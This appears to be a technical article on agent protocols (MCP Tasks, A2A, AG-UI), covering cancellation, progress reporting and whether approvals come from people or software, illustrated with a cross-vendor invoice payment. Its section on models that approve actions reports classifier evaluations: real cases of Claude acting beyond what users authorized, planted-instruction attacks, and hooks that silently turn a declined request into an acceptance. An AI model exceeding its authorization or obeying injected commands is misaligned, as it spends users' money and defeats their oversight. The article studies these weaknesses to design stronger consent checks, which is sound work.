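The last field gives the suggested wait between status checks, here five seconds. `ttlMs` sets the task's lifetime to one hour, after which the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. If a question arrives while the user is in a 90-minute meeting, the task may be gone before they can answer. A server can extend the lifetime or set no limit, and a developer who expects people to answer questions should probably allow days.

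A task is always in one of five states: `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. The `failed` state is only for errors in the protocol exchange itself. The `completed` state also covers a tool that ran and reported an error. If the bank refuses all 40 payments, the server can return a completed task whose result has the flag `isError: true`. A screen that shows a green tick for every completed task would show one for this batch, even though no payment went through.

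Hosts must treat a task's question like any other elicitation, with the same display and consent rules. Every status check returns all the open questions, so the client should recognize the ones it has already shown. Otherwise the user could see the same question every five seconds. Unlike in AG-UI, an urgent approval doesn't have to wait for the other answers, because a server may accept some while others are outstanding.

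The server should ignore an answer that arrives after its question has closed. It can still return the usual empty acknowledgement, so the client has to check the task again to learn whether the answer had any effect.

The client can only declare that it supports tasks, and the server decides each time whether to create one. A client library may poll in the background and return only the final result. Existing applications then work without changes, but their users see nothing between the request and the result.

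### What changed from the November 2025 version

Tasks first appeared in MCP's core specification in November 2025, as an experimental feature. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, compares that version with the current one. These are the differences that matter most to a person following the work:

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to create a task | The client asks for one | The server |
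| How a question arrives | Over a connection that the client has to hold open | In the reply to a status check |
| How the result arrives | Through a separate call that waits for it | In the reply to a status check |
| Listing tasks | `tasks/list` | Not available |
| Reply to a cancellation | The state of the task | An acknowledgement only |

The old way of asking questions defeated much of the purpose of tasks. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the redesign, explains that when a client received `input_required`, it had to call `tasks/result` early so the server could send its question. That call stayed open until the whole job finished, which many developers didn't want to support.

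The proposal removed task listing for security reasons. A server should list only the caller's own tasks, but many servers cannot reliably identify which tasks belong to whom. MCP's July revision also removed sessions, which could have grouped the tasks. A badly scoped list could reveal a stranger's tasks and their identifiers, which a caller might use to interfere with the stranger's work. Now a client needs each task's identifier, and servers must make the identifiers hard to guess.

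This protects users from one another, but a client that loses a task's identifier can no longer follow or stop the task. The specification recommends that clients save identifiers in durable storage but doesn't require it. If vendor B's agent crashes before saving the identifier, the payments may continue, and nobody could cancel them through the protocol. The user also can't ask for a list of everything vendor C is still doing on their behalf.

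A2A still has a `ListTasks` operation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's table of version 1.0 operations. In the invoice chain, vendor A's assistant could therefore look up a lost task at vendor B, but vendor B's agent could not do the same at vendor C.

The two versions of MCP Tasks are incompatible. In MCP's official C# development kit, when the client and server use different versions, the client gets an ordinary result instead of a task, according to the kit's page, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. During the transition, a user may be able to follow a payment batch at one vendor but not the same kind of batch at another.

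### What happens after a stop request

To stop an MCP task, the client sends its identifier:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tasks/cancel",
  "params": { "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840" }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "result": { "resultType": "complete" }
}
```

Here `complete` means only that the server has finished handling the request message, not that the work has stopped. The server must acknowledge a valid cancellation, but it decides whether and when to stop. The task may stay `working` for some time and may still end as `completed`. Model Context Protocol's official guide to the extension, *Tasks*, describes cancellation as "not always honored".

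The client doesn't have to check what happened and may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. Both sides can therefore follow the rules while the batch runs to the end and the user believes it has stopped.

The acknowledgement is weak for a practical reason. Chang and McCaffrey point out that the program receiving a cancellation often isn't the one doing the work, so any state it returned immediately would in many cases just repeat what the next status check would show. A host that handles payments should therefore check again. It could show "Stopping" after the acknowledgement and wait for a final state before it shows anything else.

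Even a task's final state may not show what happened. When a client cancels a task in the C# kit's built-in system, the kit marks the task as `cancelled` and then signals the tool to stop. A tool that doesn't respond to the signal, or receives it too late, can keep working. The kit doesn't allow a final state to change, so a later success can't replace `cancelled`. A payment could go through while its task remains `cancelled`, and only the payment records would show it.

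A2A's `CancelTask` returns the task itself, according to Google Cloud's reference. The client can see immediately whether the task is canceled or still working, much as MCP clients could before July. If the task has already ended, the agent returns an error instead. A `canceled` state describes only the remote agent's task, so other systems the agent called may still be running.

Aborting an AG-UI run is less well defined. The front end can't send messages during a run, so a Stop button often has to close the connection. According to AG-UI's *Transports*, a draft of the version 1.0 rules, the agent may keep running after the stream breaks, and the front end won't receive the rest. The front end must not report such a run as successful, but it has no outcome to report either. According to AG-UI's *HTTP + Server-Sent Events*, it also can't reconnect to the broken stream, so running the job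 again means starting a new run.

Some server developers have added their own ways to stop a run. trpc-group offers an optional `/cancel` address that a front end can use after the stream has closed, to avoid wasting model and tool resources. awakenworks' *AG-UI Protocol* describes an equivalent `interrupt` address for each thread, which also replaces any queued work. A Stop button built for one of these servers won't work with the other without changes.

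AG-UI 1.0 added a `cancelled` outcome, which lets an agent report that someone stopped the run on purpose. Under the draft rules in AG-UI's *Runs and Steps*, a front end drops an outcome it doesn't recognize and treats a run without an outcome as a success. An older front end could therefore show "Done" for a payment run that the user has just stopped.

| | MCP Tasks | A2A | AG-UI |
|---|---|---|---|
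| Stop request | `tasks/cancel` | `CancelTask` | No standard message |
| Immediate reply | Acknowledgement | The task and its state | Depends on the server |
| How to check later | `tasks/get` | `GetTask` or a subscription | The run's outcome, if the stream is still open |

Software can also send a stop request that no person asked for. The C# kit cancels a task if it remains in `input_required` for 60 status checks in a row after the client has answered every question. With five seconds between checks, that takes about five minutes. This protects the client from a faulty server, but it could also cancel a job the user has just approved if the server is slow to process the answer.

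### Stopping new work, running work and finished work

Suppose the user presses Stop when vendor C's server has paid 15 of the 40 invoices and has just sent the sixteenth payment to the bank. The request affects each part of the batch differently.

| Part of the batch | Invoices | What a stop can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | 24 | The server can leave them unpaid |
| Running | 1 | The payment may or may not go through |
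| Finished | 15 | Nothing |

Stopping a task through MCP, A2A or AG-UI does not reverse finished work. To get back money already paid, the user has to take a separate action, such as requesting a refund, which the bank or the supplier may refuse. "Stop remaining payments" is therefore a more accurate button label than "Cancel", which some users will read as a promise to undo the whole batch.

The user also needs to know which invoices the server has paid. A completed MCP task carries a result, but a cancelled one has no field for a partial result. The server can put "15 paid, 1 uncertain" in the optional status message, though software can't rely on the wording. A second tool that lists the payments in a batch would be a better design. In A2A, vendor B could attach the list to its task as an artifact.

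Each agent in the chain also has to pass a stop request to the next. If vendor A's assistant cancels its A2A task, vendor B's agent still has to send `tasks/cancel` to vendor C, because only vendor B has the identifier for vendor C's task. Vendor B could stop its own agent, report its task as canceled and leave vendor C's payments running. It would be safer for vendor B to wait until vendor C's task has reached a final state, then report the cancellation along with what vendor C had already paid.

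The risk grows with each hop. As an illustration, put the treasury agent from the A2A example between vendor B and the payment server, which makes three hops below vendor A's assistant. Assume that each hop honors a stop 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the stop takes effect all the way down is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or about 86%

The stop would fail about one time in seven. For the whole chain to reach 95%, each hop would need to honor about 98.3% of requests. The 95% figure is invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. If two vendors use the same development kit, for example, the same bug could affect both. The calculation also ignores timing.

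### How progress reaches the person

An MCP server can describe a task's progress in an optional free-text status message, which the host may show to the user or pass to the model. If the server never sets this message, the user has only the `working` status and the time of the last update, which are little help in telling whether the task is slow or stuck.

For ordinary calls, MCP can send progress notifications on the call's response stream, but it doesn't support them for tasks. A long job can therefore lose its progress bar when the server turns it into a task. The developer can put the progress in the task's status message instead, but there is no dedicated field for a count such as "15 of 40", so a host can't reliably draw a bar from it.

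Tasks do have an advantage when a connection fails. Under the July revision, if the stream for an ordinary call breaks, the reply is lost and the client has to send the call again as a new request, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. A task's handle stays valid after the connection drops, so the client can check the existing job instead of risking a second payment.

Polling also delays questions, though usually not by much. As a second illustration, suppose the payment server needs an answer and each of the three hops checks for updates every five seconds. In the worst case, each system checks just before the one below it changes state:

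| Hop | Longest wait | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Payment server to treasury agent | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Treasury agent to procurement agent | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Procurement agent to vendor A's assistant | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |

The longest delay is 15 seconds, plus processing and network time. If the checks fall at random moments, the average is 7.5 seconds. With one-minute intervals, the longest delay would be three minutes. These delays matter little for a question that someone may take an hour to notice, but they matter more after a stop request. The cancellation can travel down the chain at once, while confirmation that the work has ended may take another 15 seconds to come back.

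The last step, showing the question on the user's screen, can take far longer. If the assistant's AG-UI run has ended, no stream is open to carry the question, and the application needs another way to reach the user, such as a phone notification.

An MCP server can also push updates to clients that subscribe to particular tasks. Each update contains the task's full state, including any open questions. Servers don't have to offer this, and the C# kit doesn't yet implement it, so developers who use that kit have to poll.

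A2A offers more ways to follow a task. According to the A2A Project, a remote agent can stream status changes and pieces of an artifact as it produces them. For longer jobs, it can send updates to a web address that the client provides, which suits a user who has closed the application. A client that loses its stream can resubscribe to the task. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* adds that one task can have several subscriptions at once, so an employee and a manager could both watch a payment batch if vendor B gives both their applications access.

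An AG-UI agent can divide the run shown on the user's screen into named steps, such as "Checking invoices" and "Sending payments". Steps may overlap, and the agent must close each one before the run can finish normally. A step is only a label for part of the stream, so a closed "Sending payments" step isn't evidence that the bank accepted the payments.

### MCP logging and shared trace identifiers

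MCP also lets servers send log messages to the client, and a host can show them to the user. The July 2026 revision deprecated this feature. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't use it. A server may now send log messages only for requests in which the client asks for them, and tasks don't support log messages.

The suggested replacements for the old log messages are the error output of a program running on the user's own machine, or OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting technical records from software. Both suit engineers better. But OpenTelemetry records usually go to a monitoring system run by the company that operates the server, which the user's application may not be able to access. Most people wouldn't miss raw log lines, as long as the server puts what they need to know into status messages.

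The same revision documents how a trace can follow a request from one system to the next. A trace is a set of records about one piece of work, each covering a step such as a tool call. The host attaches an identifier called `traceparent` to its request, and each system copies the trace's identifier into its own records and into any calls it makes. A monitoring tool can then show the steps in the host, the MCP server and whatever that server calls as a single tree.

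The identifier doesn't give anyone permission to read those records. If vendors B and C both record the trace, each company's staff can normally read only what its own monitoring system has collected. To see the whole tree, the companies have to send their records to a shared system or exchange them afterward. MCP standardizes the names of the fields but not who may read the records, how long a company keeps them or what it must show the user.

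The person with the invoice therefore sees a cross-company trace only if vendor A obtains the other vendors' records and displays them. Those vendors have reason to refuse, since the records could reveal internal systems or other customers' data. A shared identifier is still useful in a dispute, because that person could give it to all three companies and each could find its part of the payment without searching by time and amount. This works only if vendor A's assistant passes the identifier to vendor B over A2A, because MCP's convention covers only MCP requests.

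AG-UI's design principles state that someone with every input and event can reconstruct what information the interface had at each moment. A full recording of the AG-UI exchange could therefore show that vendor A's screen never received the warning that vendor C had sent. A trace would help find where the warning got lost.

### Changing the goal while the work is running

People often want to correct part of a job without stopping the rest. For example, a user may notice that one invoice in a batch should be €4,000 instead of €4,200. Whether they can make that change depends on the protocol and on what the agent is doing at the time.

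| State of the work | MCP Tasks | A2A | AG-UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused with a question | An answer in the form the server requested | A message on the same task | An answer, with edited inputs if the agent allows them |
| Running | Cancel and call again | A message on the same task, if the agent can act on it | Stop the run and start another |
| Finished | A new call | A new task in the same context | A new run on the same thread |

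In MCP, a client can use `tasks/update` only to answer questions that the server has asked. If vendor C's server has asked which of two bank accounts to use, the client can't add a new amount to the answer unless the form has a field for it. A server developer can work around this with a separate tool, such as `change_payment`, that takes the batch number and the new amount. The host can then apply its usual confirmation rules to the change.

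A2A comes closest to letting a person redirect the work, because the client can send "Pay Harlow only €4,000" with the identifier of the existing task. If the agent is still working, it has to decide how the new instruction fits with the old one, and it may already have sent the payment. The client should ask for confirmation of the new amount before it shows the change as made.

Typing "stop" into a chat may not send a stop request. Over A2A, the word could be sent as an ordinary message that the remote agent has to interpret, whereas `CancelTask` has a fixed meaning. In AG-UI, the text waits until the run ends unless the application turns it into an abort. An application that controls anything irreversible should have a Stop button that works without the language model, and should treat a typed "stop" as a press of that button.

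Canceling and restarting is risky when the client doesn't check the outcome. Suppose vendor C is handling a single payment of €4,200 to Harlow Ltd as a task, and the user corrects the amount:

1. The client sends `tasks/cancel`, and the server acknowledges it.
2. The client deletes the task's identifier, as the specification allows.
3. The client calls `send_payment` again with €4,000.
4. The first payment was already on its way, and both go through.

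Harlow Ltd receives €8,200. If the client had waited for the first task to end, it would have seen the status `completed` and could have asked the supplier to return €200. If the task had ended as `cancelled`, the client should still have checked the payment records before trying again, because some servers set that status before the tool has stopped.

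## Input requests answered by software instead of a person

A payment server that sends the request "Pay this invoice?" may receive `accept` from a user who read the invoice and clicked a button, or from a script or language model that replied without showing the user anything. The response is the same in each case, so the server can't determine whether a person answered.

### What the specifications say about who answers

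The Model Context Protocol (MCP) elicitation page defines `accept` as "User explicitly approved and submitted with data". Two other official MCP pages allow answers from sources other than the user. In the description of multi round-trip requests, the client gathers information "from the user or other sources" before it repeats its call. The guide to Tasks advises client developers to present open requests "to the user or model".

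Neither phrase clearly allows a model to answer an elicitation. The same result can also carry requests meant for software, and "other sources" could refer only to those. For example, a server can request text from the client's language model or a list of the folders the server may use. In one official example, a single result contains a request for the user's GitHub username and a request for the model to name the capital of France.

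MCP's elicitation page recommends "user approval controls" but doesn't rule out automated answers. The strictest relevant rule is that clients must let users review and change form answers before they are sent. A host that sends a scripted answer without showing it to the user arguably breaks this rule, though its developer could reply that the user reviewed the answer when writing the script. The server can't tell who chose the answer, because the reply contains an action and some values but no field for that information.

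When a model answers a request for text, MCP records which model it was. In the example, the answer "Paris" comes back with the name of the model that wrote it, while the username comes back with no source.

A2A labels every message with a role, either "user" or "agent". Google Cloud's reference page *Role* defines the user role as communication "from the client to the server". According to the A2A Project, the client may be acting for "a user or another system". If an assistant acting as the client decides by itself to write "Pay €4,000", the message therefore has the same role as one that a person typed. The label is easy to misread because most chat software uses "user" for the human. A company that keeps A2A messages as evidence of consent can't use the role to prove that a person wrote them.

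### Four answerers and two questions

How much this matters depends on who or what answers and on what information the server requests. Suppose vendor C's payment server sends the question "Which date format?" because an invoice's due date is written as 05/06/2026, and later sends "Pay this invoice?".

| Who or what answers | "Which date format?" | "Pay this invoice?" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Correct, but an interruption for something the host could have known | Consent to what the screen showed |
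| A rule the person set earlier | A good use of a rule, because the preference rarely changes | Consent to the rule's terms, if the invoice falls within them |
| A model acting for the person | Usually right, if it can see the person's location or earlier invoices | The model's judgment, unless the person delegated this decision |
| A default or a timeout | Acceptable if the person can see and correct it | No consent |

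The date format is a fact about the user, so any person or program that has this information can supply it. A wrong answer could send the payment out a month early or late, but the user can correct the setting once they notice.

A model may correctly predict that the user would pay Harlow Ltd, but the user still hasn't consented to the payment. A rule written by the user comes closer to consent, because the user made a decision when they wrote it. "Pay Harlow Ltd up to €4,500 a month" is a decision about payments, whereas "answer yes to vendor C" covers any question vendor C might ask later.

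None of MCP's three actions exactly matches a timeout, but `cancel` is the closest. If a host sends `accept` after ten minutes without an answer, it falsely reports that someone approved the request.

### Software that answers elicitations

When programmers build an MCP client with an official development kit, they register a handler, a function that the kit calls whenever a server requests input. The handler can open a window and wait for the user to respond, or it can return an answer immediately.

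The SDKs' own examples answer input requests in code instead of asking a person. In Model Context Protocol's Python guide, a server requests the region for a new database, and the handler always returns `accept` with `eu-west-1`. A second version of the code "hard-codes the answer", according to a comment that marks where a real interface would go. In *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a Model Context Protocol guide to the Ruby SDK, the handler accepts every request and gives the name Alice.

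These are short teaching examples, and a fixed answer is the simplest way to make them run. They also show how little the server can check. In the official TypeScript guide, Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, an example server requests confirmation before it deploys software. The server checks that the answer fits the schema and that the value is `true`, so a handler that always returns `true` passes both checks.

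The Python kit also hides the exchange from the rest of the program. It calls the handler and repeats the request, for up to ten rounds of questions by default, then returns only the final result. A developer who wants to log each question and answer has to write this loop by hand. If the developer registers no handler, the call fails with an error, which is safer than an invented answer.

On the A2A side, AG2's `hitl_hook` can likewise be any function that returns text, whether or not a person is involved.

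Finished products also let users automate answers. Claude Code normally shows a server's question in a dialog. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can instead have it answered by a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a particular moment. In the official example, a server called `issue-tracker` repeatedly requests a project key, and the hook replies `DOCS`. The user sees no dialog, and the server receives an ordinary `accept`. The user can confirm that the hook answered by checking for a line in Claude Code's debug log.

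The example hook answers a request only if the project key is the form's single field, and leaves every other request to the user. Without that check, it would answer every request from the server, because Claude Code selects the hook by the server's name and not by the request's content.

A hook can also accept a request to open a web page. Claude Code then skips the dialog and never opens the page, so nobody sees the address. The server still receives `accept`, which should mean that the user agreed to visit the page.

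A different hook runs after the user has answered and can replace the answer. Anthropic warns developers to first check what the user chose, because otherwise the hook "turns a declined request into an accepted one". Suppose a user has a hook that fills in usernames for vendor C's server but lacks this check. The user declines a payment, and the hook sends `accept` with a username. A server that checks only the action would make the payment.

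The user may not have written the rule. When a user runs Claude Code without its interactive screen, it treats the current folder as trusted and runs any hooks stored there. A project downloaded from the internet could therefore include hooks that answer a server's input requests. In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't run these hooks until the user accepts a trust dialog.

Hooks can also answer a host's own confirmation prompts. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent, a script can allow or deny a tool call before the user sees a prompt, according to the *cli hooks reference*.

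### Models that approve actions

OpenAI's Codex lets users choose who reviews its requests for approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, the user reviews them by default, and the alternative is `auto_review`. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a separate reviewer agent that handles eligible requests to go beyond the sandbox.

Some of those requests can come from MCP servers. *Codex CLI Guardian Approval*, a developer's guide (Vaughan, 2026), lists elicitations among the categories that the reviewer agent may handle. Requests for additional permissions always go to the user, so the reviewer can't widen its own authority. A question like "Pay this invoice?" is at least as serious as many permission requests, but a model may handle it because it arrives as an elicitation.

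OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it sees. To test usability, OpenAI measured how often Auto-review would have blocked requests that its own staff had approved in March 2026. Some of those approvals may have been mistaken, because people who click through prompts are poor judges. OpenAI tested safety separately, partly with synthetic examples, because its internal traffic contains few dangerous requests.

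Anthropic has published more detailed error rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The results come from four sets of dangerous actions:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Let through by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude went further than the user had authorized | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands inserted into paid testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
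| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | Not given | 7% |

The 52 real cases are closest to everyday use, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so mistakes that nobody noticed are missing. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff.

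In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Software that approves payments could make the same mistake with "sort out Harlow's invoice", which might mean pay it, query it or file it.

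Delegation makes this kind of mistake more likely. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had authorized it. Anthropic also runs the classifier before the handoff, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. If vendor A sends vendor B an A2A message with the role "user", vendor B cannot make that comparison unless vendor A also sends the original conversation.

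The paid testers allow a direct comparison between people and software, since both judged the same commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from the totals:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

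The classifier alone let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have reduced that to 110, so asking these testers about every action would have added almost nothing. But the testers had little at stake, and the result may differ when a few important questions are asked separately from routine prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the testers' results because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

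In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access, and in 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review also keeps Codex in its sandbox, so the drop can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. OpenAI has since released a new version, which could change the result.

Ambiguous requests may be much harder than these figures suggest. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of 128 ambiguous situations in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. All of these tests concern tool calls, so they don't measure how often a model answers an elicitation as the user would have.

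### Simulated users in experiments

Researchers also use models in place of people to test whether an agent benefits from asking for help. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025) describes one such experiment, run on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and have short, checkable answers. Magentic-UI is a research system that browses the web, shows the user its plan and can ask questions as it works.

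Working alone, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. With a simulated user that had extra information about each task, it answered 51.9%. It asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, and in those it asked about 1.1 times on average. The simulated user could also comment on the plan, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

The result suggests that a few questions can help a lot if the person answering knows something the agent doesn't. But part of the gain may come from the simulated user doing the task itself, since it gave the final answer whenever Magentic-UI had none.

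Microsoft considers the experiment a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the system asks. That would hold for users as attentive and well informed as the simulated one, but real users also miss notifications, misread questions and approve things out of habit. The experiment didn't measure these failures, and because its questions had known correct answers, it couldn't test whether someone meant to consent. The 51.9% result supports building agents that ask good questions, but it doesn't show how well real people will answer them.

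### When an automatic answer is reasonable

The best argument for automatic answers is that people have limited attention. If software supplies the date format and the project key and approves harmless file edits, the user has more attention left for decisions such as approving a payment. This matters because people who get too many requests tend to approve them without checking, a problem known as approval fatigue. Software can also answer at night, when the work would otherwise wait until morning.

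The strongest objection is that the system that asked may treat a machine's answer as the customer's. Vendor C's server may record "approved by the customer" and release money that it would not have released on a machine's answer. If the customer later disputes the payment, vendor C has an `accept`, which its protocol defines as explicit approval, but the customer can truthfully say that they never saw the question.

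This objection doesn't apply to every automatic answer. Vendor C has reason to care whether a person approved the payment, but not whether a person typed the date format. At present it can't specify that only a person may answer. The server already has the information about which question needs consent, so it would help to add a field to the request that says a person must answer, and a truthful record in the reply of whether one did.

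### Recording who answered

Answer provenance is a record of who or what produced a reply. MCP has no such field for elicitations. If it added one, the reply to "Pay this invoice?" might look like this (`answeredBy` is invented for illustration):

```json
{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": { "pay": true },
  "answeredBy": {
    "type": "rule",
    "rule": "Harlow Ltd, up to €4,500 a month",
    "setAt": "2026-09-01T09:00:00Z"
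  }
}
```

Vendor C could accept an answer from software for a regular bill but require one from a person for a new supplier. If a model answered, the record would name the model and the instruction that authorized it to answer. If the request timed out, the record would show how long the host had waited.

Yao and colleagues propose that a host declare that it obtains human approval. This would be less precise than recording whether a person or software gave each answer. That record needs to accompany each answer because the same copy of Claude Code can show one question to the user and pass the next to a hook, so a single declaration for the whole host would sometimes be wrong.

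A host could start sending such a field now without breaking anything, because MCP recommends that servers ignore information they don't recognize. For the same reason, the field would have no effect until server developers agreed on its meaning.

The field would also be only a claim by the host. MCP forbids servers to trust a client's unverified claim about who the user is, and a claim about whether a person answered deserves the same caution. If servers began to refuse answers generated by rules, some developers would be tempted to label every answer "person" to keep their products working. Recording where answers came from is still useful among companies that deal honestly with each other, since it prevents misunderstandings and lets one company hold a false label against another.

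The user also needs to see the record in the conversation, since few people will look for it in a debug log. A line such as "Your rule answered vendor C: pay €4,200" would let them notice a bad rule the first time it ran.

### Signatures and proof of presence

A digital signature is harder to fake than a label. The user's device signs the question, the amount and the answer, and the server checks the signature with a public key. Nobody can change the amount without invalidating the signature. But a signature proves only that someone or something used the key. If the host stores the key where a script can reach it, a hook can sign its own answer. The Agent Payments Protocol deals with this by giving the user and the agent separate keys.

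Proof of presence adds evidence that a person was at the device. Web Authentication, the standard behind passkeys, provides this evidence for website logins. The website sends a random value called a challenge, and the device signs it after the person touches a security key or uses a fingerprint or PIN. The signed data has one flag for whether someone was present and another for whether the device verified them.

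MCP servers can already use this through URL mode:

1. The server returns a link to its own payment page in place of a form.
2. The page shows the payee and the amount and asks for the user's passkey.
3. The user confirms on their phone, which signs the challenge.
4. The server checks the signature and records the approval for that invoice.
5. The client repeats its call, and the server makes the payment.

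If a hook answers `accept` here, the page never opens, so the server has no signature and doesn't pay. An ordinary login check would be weaker than a fingerprint check, because an agent that controls the user's browser may already be logged in but normally can't provide a fingerprint.

The server has to tie the challenge to one invoice, or an approval for €40 could be used for a €4,000 payment. Even then, a fingerprint shows that the person was present but not that they read the page. This check also interrupts the user and requires the server developer to provide a website, so it makes sense for approving a payment but not for choosing a date format.

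### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human involvement a legal requirement for some systems. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 covers high-risk AI systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor how it works;
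- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

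The listed uses include hiring, grading exams and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Paying a supplier's invoice is not among them, so Article 14 would not normally cover the invoice chain. It could cover an agent that uses the same protocols to screen job applicants.

Article 14 requires oversight by people, whom the Act calls "natural persons", and that oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. A person doesn't have to approve every action, and the article doesn't forbid using a classifier to approve routine ones. A recruitment company that relied on elicitation for this oversight could not show from the `accept` messages alone that a person had taken part.

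The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. WS-HumanTask could support this rule by identifying the first approver and excluding them from the second task. With MCP elicitation, two `accept` replies could come from two people, one person or one script.

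## One approval followed through three vendors' systems

Nadia works in the accounts department of a company that buys from Harlow Ltd. She asks vendor A's assistant to pay Harlow's latest invoice, for €48,000. The assistant delegates the job over A2A to vendor B's procurement agent, which has no screen. That agent calls the `send_payment` tool on vendor C's server over MCP. The invoice lists a bank account that Harlow has never used. Harlow may have changed banks, or someone may have forged the invoice, so vendor C's server requests confirmation before it pays.

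AG-UI calls the three protocols complementary and describes chains like this as a normal use of them. But the rules for MCP elicitations, A2A tasks and AG-UI interrupts each cover a single hop, so vendors A and B have to write the translations between the protocols.

### The question in three formats

Vendor C's server answers vendor B's tool call with a question:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
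  "requestState": "(protected string)",
  "inputRequests": {
    "new_account": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Pay Harlow Ltd €48,000 to the account ending 7741? Earlier payments went to the account ending 2093.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "required": ["pay"],
          "properties": { "pay": { "type": "boolean" } }
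        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Vendor B's agent pauses its own task and writes a question for vendor A:

```json
{
  "id": "task-92",
  "contextId": "ctx-7",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-5",
      "taskId": "task-92",
      "contextId": "ctx-7",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "Harlow Ltd has new bank details. Should I go ahead with the €48,000 payment?" }
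      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Vendor A's assistant turns that into an interrupt for Nadia's screen:

```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "invoices",
  "runId": "run-12",
  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [
      {
        "id": "ask-4",
        "reason": "confirmation",
        "message": "Harlow Ltd has new bank details. Pay the €48,000 invoice?",
        "responseSchema": {
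          "type": "object",
          "required": ["approved"],
          "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } }
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

All three messages are valid, and each is a fair summary of the one before. But Nadia can't see either account number, so she has nothing to compare with Harlow's earlier invoices. She also can't see that vendor C raised the question.

MCP requires the client to show which server sent the question, but here the client is vendor B's agent, which has no user to show it to. The rule doesn't extend to vendor A. The server's name can be lost even under the Agent Client Protocol, which has rules for coding agents that forward MCP questions. It requires the editor to identify the agent, but the user can't see which MCP server is behind the agent unless the agent names it in the message.

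Vendor B also chose the less suitable of A2A's two paused states. Its developer probably matched MCP's `input_required` to the A2A state with the same name. The other state, `auth-required`, is meant for approvals like this one and normally requires the agent to explain what it needs. AGNTCY expects the same confusion between MCP Tasks and A2A, where a single approval could appear as `input_required` on one hop and `auth-required` on the next.

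The interrupt has the reason `confirmation` because vendor A's assistant never proposed a call to `send_payment`. If it had, Nadia's screen could have shown the payee, amount and account from the tool's inputs, but those inputs are at vendor B.

### What each translation keeps

In the table, "by rule" means the protocols require the vendor to pass the information on, and "by choice" means the vendor can choose whether to pass it on.

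| Information | Vendor B, between MCP and A2A | Vendor A, between A2A and AG-UI | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | By choice | By choice | Lost at vendor B |
| Amount and account | By choice | By choice | Amount kept, account lost at vendor B |
| Deadline | Lost | By choice, if vendor A knows it | Never leaves vendor C |
| Whether she refused or dismissed the question | By choice | By choice | Depends on the wording of vendor A's reply |
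| Who answered | Lost | By choice | Lost at vendor B at the latest |

No rule requires any item in the table to be passed along. The deadline is lost first, because vendor C's server stores the expiry time in `requestState`, which vendor B must not interpret. AG-UI has an `expiresAt` field that could show Nadia a deadline, but vendor A has no value to put in it. Vendor C could have written the expiry time in its message, but vendor B could still have left it out.

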